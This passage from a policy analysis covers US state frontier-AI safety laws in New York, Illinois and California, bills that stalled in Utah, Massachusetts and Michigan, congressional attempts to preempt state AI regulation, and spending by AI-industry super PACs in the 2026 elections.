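| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Same as New York |
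| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Whistleblowers | Protects certain employees | No special protection | Protects certain employees |
| Statement of ownership | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but January 2028 for the framework and audit |

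Neither New York's June 2025 text nor the amended law requires an audit. Legislators had cut that requirement from an earlier draft, and Illinois enacted a similar one. Cooley nevertheless says the 2026 amendments removed an audit requirement from New York's law, and WTOP reports that the state requires a single audit when a developer first becomes large enough.

In Illinois, an auditor must have experience working with experts in frontier AI safety and no financial interest in the developer. The developer pays for the audit, but the payment cannot depend on the result. The auditor can read unredacted documents, though the developer may insist that this happen on its premises. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

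The audit checks whether a company has followed its own framework and the law's disclosure rules, not whether a model is safe to release. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, who helped shape the bill, said a developer could do everything in its plan, have an auditor confirm it, and still release something risky, according to a Capitol News Illinois story republished by WTOP.

Anthropic and OpenAI supported the bill, and Anthropic sent representatives to the signing. TechNet, the trade association, objected, much as it had in California, that private auditors would be making "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. The complaint has some merit, because the law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards" but doesn't define these for AI. Still, legislators could answer it more easily because two of the companies they were regulating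 had accepted the audits.

The delay until 2028 may threaten the audit requirement more than TechNet's arguments did. Opponents of Colorado's AI law used a similar delay to get most of it repealed. But Illinois's law has a much narrower set of opponents, because no landlord or small employer has to comply with it.

### The bills that stalled

Similar bills failed or stalled elsewhere. The clearest case is Utah's HB 286, by Republican Representative Doug Fiefia. It would have required frontier developers to publish safety and child protection plans and report incidents, with penalties of up to $3 million, according to Deseret News' *Trump White House pressures Utah lawmakers to back off AI transparency law* (2026).

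On 12 February 2026 the White House sent legislators a one-sentence memo calling Utah's HB 286 "unfixable" (White House, *Opposition to Utah HB 286*, 2026). The bill's Senate sponsor, Michael McKell, said the administration had national security concerns but did not explain them when KUER (2026) asked. Utah Public Radio (2026) reported that the Republican majority leader of the Utah House then moved to set the bill aside, and that it never got a final vote.

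Melissa McKay of the Child First Policy Center, a Utah group that supported the bill, told Axios that the memo "created enough confusion and conflicting opinions to doom it" (*White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny*, 2026). She had an interest in blaming Washington, but the timing supports her account. The bill failed even though Fiefia had included protections for children, a subject that President Trump's executive order on state AI laws had exempted.

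In Massachusetts, Senator Barry Finegold filed an AI safety bill in January 2025. A committee redrafted it that October, borrowing SB 53's title and $500 million revenue threshold, according to BillTrack50. The redraft also included a fund to support AI companies. The bill then went to the Senate's Ways and Means Committee, which examines spending, and the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act promoting economic development with emerging artificial intelligence models and safety* (2025) lists no later step. The cost of the fund may have held up the bill, but no public vote or statement confirms this.

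Michigan's HB 4668 was closer to New York's first draft. Representative Sarah Lightner, a Republican, introduced the bill in June 2025, and it included safety protocols, outside audits and whistleblower protections. Within weeks, Bloomberg Government's *Michigan Bipartisan Bill to Restrict Advanced AI Faces Gridlock* (2025) described its chances as poor. The House Judiciary Committee approved it that September (MichiganVotes' *2025 House Bill 4668*, 2025), but by March 2026 it was stuck in a second committee (LegiList's *HB 4668*).

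The Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank, argued that Lightner's bills would drive AI development out of Michigan, probably to Asia (*AI bills in Michigan House follow heavy-handed and punitive regulatory approach*). This is hard to accept because the bills would apply wherever a company sells its models, but it is unclear whether the argument influenced the committee.

Illinois also had a failed bill, HB 4705, which combined duties on frontier developers with rules for chatbots. The House sent it back to its Rules Committee in March 2026, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *HB4705*. Its supporters lost less than supporters of Utah's bill did, because SB 315 passed two months later.

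Outside California, then, two of six bills became law, in two of five states. Connecticut could count as a partial success, since it protects whistleblowers at frontier developers but requires no safety framework. By comparison, MultiState counted well over 1,000 AI bills and more than 100 AI laws in 2025, which suggests that roughly one in ten passed. The frontier bills seem to have done better, but six is a small number, and others may have died in committee unnoticed.

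CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of frontier AI rules, finds that the strictest approaches failed while more moderate ones became law. New York's amendments fit this pattern, but moderate bills failed in Utah and Massachusetts. Illinois enacted the strictest of the three laws by the widest margin among the vote counts available here. Moderation may help a bill, but the positions of the governor and majority party mattered at least as much.

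### State-approved verifiers in Connecticut and Virginia

California's SB 813 lets approved organisations verify AI systems for companies that want it. Connecticut and Virginia had already enacted verification laws, according to a law firm's analysis on Mondaq. After its bill on discriminatory AI was vetoed, Virginia followed in 2026 with HB 797, which doesn't regulate high-risk systems directly, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026). Engine lobbies for start-ups, which have reason to prefer this design. HB 797 shares little content with the vetoed bill, so it is not a successor to it.

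These laws could supply part of what Illinois lacks. California's commission on auditing standards is due to be set up by July 2027, six months before Illinois's audit requirement begins. If the commission works quickly, Illinois auditors could use its standards. It is unclear whether Fathom, SB 813's sponsor, also took the idea to Connecticut and Virginia.

### Why the text spread

Legislators cannot have learned much from SB 53's results. The Massachusetts committee filed its redraft on 8 October 2025, nine days after Newsom signed the law (Massachusetts Legislature's *Senate No. 2630* (2025)). Hochul proposed California's text before the law took effect, and Illinois acted less than five months after it did. They could learn only about its politics. Newsom had rejected one bill and signed another, so they knew roughly what a governor worried about the industry would accept.

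IAPP's *The new frontier* calls New York's alignment a "Sacramento Effect", meaning that other places adopt California's rules. The name fits but doesn't explain why they adopt them. Shared drafting is part of the reason. Illinois's SB 315 combines California's whistleblower protections with New York's penalties and ownership statements, and it repeats an apparent mistake in New York's law. Both laws set a daily fine for operating a "large frontier model" without filing a statement, but neither defines that term. Illinois also charges developers a "fee" but penalises them for unpaid "assessments", the word New York uses.

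Advocates also carried ideas between states, which helps explain why similar bills appeared in several of them. The Secure AI Project co-sponsored SB 53, helped shape the Illinois bill and testified for Michigan's, according to MIRS's *What Guardrails Are Needed For AI*. Utah's bill and Illinois's HB 4705 both required a "public safety and child protection plan", so they probably share a source. Some bills with the same advocates or wording failed.

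Developers' preferences explain more about what survived. A company that has written a framework for California can publish it in Illinois with little extra work. OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told Illinois senators that the company wanted federal rules but that "aligned frameworks" in California, New York and Illinois could set a national direction. Legislators estimate that these states have about 20% of the country's population but 40% of its AI market, WTOP reported.

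New York's bill lost its strictest provision under industry pressure, as happened in the states that copied Washington's privacy bill. Illinois legislators, however, added an audit requirement that California and New York had both dropped. This is only weak evidence that strict laws can spread against developers' wishes, because Anthropic and OpenAI supported the requirement.

The New York and Illinois laws based on SB 53 also differ from the later right-to-repair laws in Texas and Kansas, which repeated earlier exemptions and added to them. New York left out California's whistleblower protections but shortened the reporting deadline and raised the penalty for repeat violations. Illinois kept both of New York's changes, restored the whistleblower protections and added an audit requirement. Neither state lets officials block a dangerous release, although New York's legislature had voted in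 June 2025 to prohibit such releases.

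## The repeated attempts in Congress to block state AI laws

The White House memo against Utah's bill was part of a wider campaign for preemption, meaning a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject. The Senate rejected a broad preemption proposal in July 2025. Supporters also tried several other routes, but Congress had not passed a preemption law by December 2026.

Supporters of preemption include President Trump, technology trade associations and some of the richest investors in AI, so it is a good test of how much wealthy backers can help a rejected proposal. In the states, technology companies mostly defend existing law against new bills, but in Congress they face the unusual difficulty of having to seek a change themselves.

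### The moratorium in the budget bill

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed Trump's budget bill by 215 votes to 214. One clause would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing most laws on AI models, AI systems and automated decisions, without putting federal rules in their place.

Most bills need 60 of the 100 Senate votes to end debate, but certain budget bills need only a simple majority. Every clause in such a bill must concern the federal budget, so Senator Ted Cruz of Texas tied the moratorium to broadband funding. States that wanted a share of a new $500 million fund would have had to suspend their AI laws.

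Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors opposed the moratorium. Tennessee has a law protecting musicians from AI copies of their voices. One of its senators, Marsha Blackburn, agreed with Cruz on a five-year version that exempted such laws, but withdrew her support a day later. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

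That margin hid a good deal of support for preemption. Cruz voted to remove the clause once his compromise had collapsed, and other supporters had no reason to vote publicly for a clause that was going to be removed anyway. Lopsided votes in California can similarly hide members' doubts about a bill.

### The defence bill and the executive order

Supporters tried again within five months. In November 2025 House Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes, and Trump publicly urged them to do so. Three dozen state attorneys general objected, as did some prominent Republicans, including Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis. House leaders never published an agreed text, and the defence bill needed Democratic votes in the Senate. In early December they dropped the idea and said they would look for another bill to attach it to.

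The film industry waited 13 years to try again after SOPA failed. Preemption probably came back faster because the president was leading the effort, and because voters had not sent millions of angry messages before its defeat, as they had with SOPA.

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365. An executive order directs federal agencies and cannot repeal a state law. The order told the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, much as Cruz had proposed. The White House said it would not target laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers and children, according to the Associated Press's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*.

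The order has had little legal effect so far. In June 2026 the Associated Press reported no sign that the administration had sued a state or withheld money. The Justice Department had joined xAI's case against Colorado, but the state replaced its law before a court ruled on the department's argument.

On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that laws like Colorado's were "impliedly preempted" wherever they conflicted with federal regulation. The privacy group EPIC replied that the commission had no power to preempt state law.

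The political effect was larger, at least in Republican states. Florida's House refused to advance an AI bill that DeSantis wanted, and its speaker said Trump had made clear that the federal government should be in charge. Utah's bill stalled after the White House memo. Nationwide, though, legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press.

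### The White House framework and the House bills

On 20 March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would override conflicting state laws. It also asked for laws to protect children, intellectual property and free speech.

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the first detailed House proposal on 4 June. Their discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would have blocked state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reported that the draft covered only laws on AI development, so states could still have regulated many uses of AI.

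In return for a three-year freeze on state AI laws, the draft would have required the most advanced developers to undergo audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours, and a safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. On 16 June, 203 state legislators from 42 states wrote that companies would use the freeze to attack state laws in court. They included Doug Fiefia, the Republican author of Utah's AI bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

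Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It covers only developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's SB 53. The bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws. Because the bar applies to "new" obligations, laws already in force might stand, but legislators probably could not strengthen them. States could still protect minors and regulate the businesses that use AI.

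On 19 November, after the Democrats' election victories, Trahan published an outline that reversed this clause. Under "floor preemption", the federal law would override only weaker state laws and leave stricter ones in force. According to a Politico report summarised by Lau and colleagues, Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

| Attempt | Vehicle | State laws it would block | Offered in return | State of play in December 2026 |
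|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Budget bill | Most AI regulation, for ten years | Nothing | Removed by the Senate, 99 to 1 |
| Autumn 2025 | Defence bill | No agreed text | No agreed text | Dropped by House leaders |
| Executive Order 14365, December 2025 | Presidential order | "Onerous" laws, through lawsuits and funding conditions | Nothing binding | In force, but untested in court |
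| White House framework, March 2026 | Request to Congress | Laws that conflict with a light national standard | Laws on children, intellectual property and free speech | Not enacted |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Discussion draft | Laws on AI development, for three years | Audits twice a year | Not enacted |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Separate bill | New duties on developers in three areas | National rules for frontier developers | Awaiting Trahan's revision |
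| Trahan's outline, November 2026 | Revision of the FRONTIER Act | Only laws weaker than the federal one | Wider incident reporting, and audits of AI that helps to build new models | Full text unpublished |

Within a year, the supporters of preemption narrowed their demands from a ten-year ban on nearly all state AI laws to a limit on state laws in three subjects. The July bill can still count as a successor to the moratorium because it is also meant to stop states from regulating developers. Trahan's outline would protect the strict state laws that the moratorium's backers wanted to remove, so it doesn't count as a successor.

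### Arguments for and against a national law

The usual argument for preemption is that state laws conflict. At a debate on 1 December, Matt Schruers, head of the trade association CCIA, gave the example of laws that require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal data needed to do so. He added that states might define AI products differently, and that small businesses might leave states where compliance was too hard (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

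CCIA estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. However, $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue, which depends on CCIA's assumption that preemption would speed up AI adoption.

A second argument concerns commerce between states. A developer normally trains one model for the whole country, so a California rule about training also affects people who cannot vote in California. Congress clearly has the power to set a national rule, but it is less clear that state laws are unconstitutional when Congress has not set one. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law on how farmers raise pigs, although nearly all the pork it affected came from other states.

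Trump's main argument is that a patchwork of state laws could make the United States lose its lead over China. This argument is weaker against the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois because they don't delay the release of new models. Their requirements are also unlikely to slow down companies spending many billions of dollars on computing power.

Opponents of preemption reply that states act because Congress doesn't. Fiefia called states "laboratories of democracy" at the December debate and said, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." Alan Butler of EPIC argued that Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them nationally, which would give companies a common standard without taking any protections away from the public.

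The two sides partly agree. On 22 November the National Governors Association, which represents governors of both parties, said the federal government should oversee national and international risks while states govern the use of AI in fields they already regulate, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. Fiefia also thinks catastrophic risks that cross state lines are a federal matter.

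The case for a national law is therefore strongest for frontier AI, but state frontier laws conflict less than most. New York and Illinois copied much of California's text, and a developer can comply in all three states by meeting the shortest deadline and strictest duty found in any of them. The conflicts Schruers described are mostly about children and privacy, and the FRONTIER Act would leave state protections for minors in place.

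### The crypto industry's example

Investors in AI had seen the cryptocurrency industry gain influence in Congress through a super PAC, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give to candidates. In 2024, the industry's main super PAC, Fairshake, and its affiliates spent about $40 million against Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee. Brown lost, and *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) quotes Fairshake as saying that "thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate". Trump won Ohio easily that year, so Brown might have lost without that spending.

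The next Congress took up the GENIUS Act, a bill on stablecoins, which are digital tokens designed to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. The industry wanted federal rules that would make them a recognised form of payment. On 8 May 2025 the bill won only 48 of the 60 Senate votes it needed to go forward. Several Democrats who had previously supported it withheld their support, partly over money laundering and partly because Trump's family had a crypto business.

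Negotiators then added limits on technology companies that issue stablecoins and stronger protection for customers if an issuer fails. The revised bill did not stop the president's family from profiting. On 19 May it passed the same procedural vote by 66 to 32, and on 17 June it passed the Senate by 68 to 30. Trump signed it in July.

The stablecoin bill recovered faster than any other rejected bill, although strictly it did not return, because it had never died. Fear of Fairshake probably helped, but the Democrats also won concessions, and most of them had objected to the terms rather than the idea. Preemption is harder to win support for because it would take power away from governors, attorneys general and state legislators, who are well organised and have allies in both parties. The stablecoin bill had no comparable group of opponents.

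Fairshake had a much worse election in 2026. The crypto industry spent $64 million to keep Brown from returning to the Senate, but he won. By White's count, Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races where they were favourites but only 10 of 18 competitive ones, so its high overall success rate comes mostly from backing favourites. A member of Congress who noticed this would have less reason to fear Fairshake.

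### The money on each side

Leading the Future, the largest network of super PACs against strict AI regulation, began in August 2025. It copied Fairshake's structure and shares a strategist with it, according to Citation Needed, a project that tracks election spending. The main committee passes money to Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. An affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, does not have to name its donors.

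Leading the Future's main committee received $50.3 million between August and December 2025, spent $11 million and had $39.3 million left, according to its filing (Leading the Future, 2026). The network claimed a total of $125 million for the second half of 2025, including its affiliates and nonprofits, NOTUS (2026) reported. By July 2026, its three super PACs had together raised $75.8 million, by Citation Needed's count of the filings.

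Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The other largest donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, as well as Ron Conway, the investor whom Scott Alexander suspected of influencing the veto of SB 1047.

The rival network, Public First, wants stricter safeguards and opposes preemption unless the federal rules are strong. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, run its party committees. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave $20 million to the network's nonprofit, Public First Action. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic has barred the nonprofit from using the company's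 money on elections. This condition has limited effect, because a gift for other work can free up money for campaigns. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately gave $1 million.

The table gives each network's results as reported in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. The figure for Public First comes from the group itself.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
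|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light national rules that override state laws | Stricter rules, with state laws kept unless federal ones are strong |
| Spending on the 2026 elections | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

These totals add up to about $117 million, but a tracker based on federal filings shows that AI super PACs spent $79 million on House and Senate races. The larger sum may include state races and work by nonprofits. By either measure, the supporters of regulation were not short of money, unlike the right-to-repair campaign. But they depend heavily on one AI developer and its staff, whose interests could change.

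Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because it mostly supported candidates in safe seats. The most its affiliates spent on a competitive general election was $4.8 million in support of Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, who lost. Leading the Future also spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida and then endorsed state AI regulation.

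Meta set up committees mainly for state elections. In February 2026, it gave $1.37 million to one in Texas, Forge the Future, according to the anonymous tracker *AI PAC Independent Expenditures*. Another, Making Our Tomorrow, spent money on races in Illinois. A June edition, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, reported that Meta's committees had spent only $1.9 million, though it may have missed some state filings.

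### The campaign against Alex Bores

Bores, an author of New York's RAISE Act, ran for Congress in Manhattan. The seat is safely Democratic, so the June 2026 primary effectively decided who would hold it. By White's count, Leading the Future's Democratic arm spent more than $8.1 million against him, nearly three times the $2.9 million his campaign had raised by a few weeks before the vote.

Public First spent about $15 million to support Bores. Sledge found a slightly lower total in federal records, $21.3 million for the two networks together. The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount* reports that Leading the Future blamed "Anthropic and its allies" for starting the contest and said they had spent $21 million on Bores through five super PACs.

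Bores came second to Micah Lasher, another state legislator, after the industry spent $8 million on the race. Fortune (2026) reported that observers had expected Lasher to win and that he had $10 million in support from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg, so the result doesn't show that attacking Bores worked. Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, so voters did not reject AI regulation by choosing him, and he may vote in Congress much as Bores would have.

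The campaign also damaged Leading the Future. Brockman backed out of a second gift of $25 million after many OpenAI employees protested, and Conway said he would not donate again. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending by late October had gone to contested general elections.

### Scott Wiener's election to Congress

Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, ran for the San Francisco seat that Nancy Pelosi was giving up. Pelosi, who had opposed SB 1047, endorsed his opponent, Connie Chan, a fellow Democrat with union support. Chan conceded the day after the November election (Los Angeles Times, *State Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Pelosi in San Francisco House seat*, 2026). With just over half of the votes counted, Wiener led by 55% to 44% (KTVU, *Scott Wiener defeats Connie Chan in California's District 11 race*).

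Public First gave $3 million to a committee that supported him, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, which relays a TechCrunch story. Leading the Future seems not to have opposed him, at least in the first round. By early July its network had spent about $8 million opposing Democrats nationwide, roughly what it had spent on Bores.

Wiener had served in the state senate for a decade and was well known for his work on housing and gay rights. His win shows that a politician can write two AI safety bills and still win an election, though he might have lost if he had faced the kind of campaign Bores did.

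### Whether the money deters authors

The results of two races cannot show whether a super PAC has deterred other legislators. It succeeds if they decide not to write AI bills, but those decisions leave no record. Bores's defeat could frighten them even if the money did not affect the result. To detect deterrence, researchers would have to compare the bills that legislators introduced before and after June 2026, ideally in states where they had different reasons to fear a well-funded opponent.

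Some evidence points against a strong effect. Illinois legislators passed SB 315 almost unanimously in May 2026, while the campaign against Bores was under way. Other sponsors of AI bills did well. Manny Rutinel, who helped carry Colorado's 2024 law through its House, won a seat in Congress with Public First's help. In Utah, Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary, 69.5% to 30.5%.

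A bill's author may now also expect millions of dollars in support from Public First if Leading the Future attacks, which may be enough to keep an ambitious legislator from backing down. But the support may not reach every author, and it did not save Bores. The risk is probably greatest for a little-known legislator in a low-turnout primary.

Public opinion may matter more than either network. In an NBC exit poll, two thirds of voters said AI would do more harm than good. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Many of those voters were probably thinking about electricity bills or jobs, which gives members of Congress a reason to be seen opposing AI companies but less reason to work on catastrophic risk.

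### How the companies changed their positions

In March 2025 OpenAI asked the Trump administration to shield developers from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. By May 2026 it supported compulsory audits in Illinois, and on 9 September it called for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported. In October its chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI money in politics was clearly not working, according to Stan.

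OpenAI's new position is compatible with preemption, because a company can want binding federal rules and still want them to replace state laws, especially once several states have passed strict ones. OpenAI now offers more in exchange for preemption. Leading the Future has moved in the same direction, at least in public, and told The New Republic that "any claim that we oppose regulation is flat wrong".

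Anthropic has been more consistent. In June 2025, Amodei publicly opposed the ten-year moratorium, which would have blocked state laws without replacing them with federal rules. He later called for mandatory federal tests. CCIA still wants a single national standard, but it was not among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted in support of the FRONTIER Act.

The states probably caused some of this movement. As long as no state had a law on frontier AI, developers could hope to avoid regulation. Once California, New York and Illinois had passed such laws, developers could avoid regulation only through an act of Congress. California's privacy law had similarly persuaded Amazon and others to promote a milder one.

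### What the Democratic victories change

In the Congress that meets in January 2027, Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to Lau and colleagues. They will also chair the committees, so a broad moratorium now has little chance. But they are four votes short of the 60 needed to end debate in the Senate and far short of the number needed to override a veto, so they can block preemption more easily than they can pass strict federal rules.

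Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that Trump's veto leaves room only for light national rules. The veto bargaining model suggests that this depends on how strict state laws are. Suppose Trump's ideal is 2 on the scale of strictness and state laws stand at 5. He would sign a federal law as strict as 5 if it replaced the state laws, because it would leave him no further from his ideal than they do. If the states moved to 7, he would accept a federal law at 7.

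Trahan's floor would remove this incentive, because Trump would be accepting federal rules without overriding any stricter state law. The model therefore predicts a veto, though he might still sign if public anger about AI made a veto politically damaging. Otherwise, the Democrats would have to agree to preempt some stricter state laws, perhaps only those covering frontier developers, in return for strong federal duties.

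Democrats in Congress may prefer to wait. Their party will hold 30 governorships in January, six more than before, and will have full control of six more state governments. New state laws would give companies and Trump more reason to want a federal law, which would improve the Democrats' bargaining position. In the meantime, the executive order will remain in force, and the Justice Department could still sue a state.

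The FRONTIER Act expires with the current Congress, so Trahan will have to introduce it again. In Utah, Fiefia said at the December debate that he would bring back his AI bill in the coming session, when he will be a state senator. If the White House objects again, his fellow Republicans will have to decide whether to defer to it a second time.
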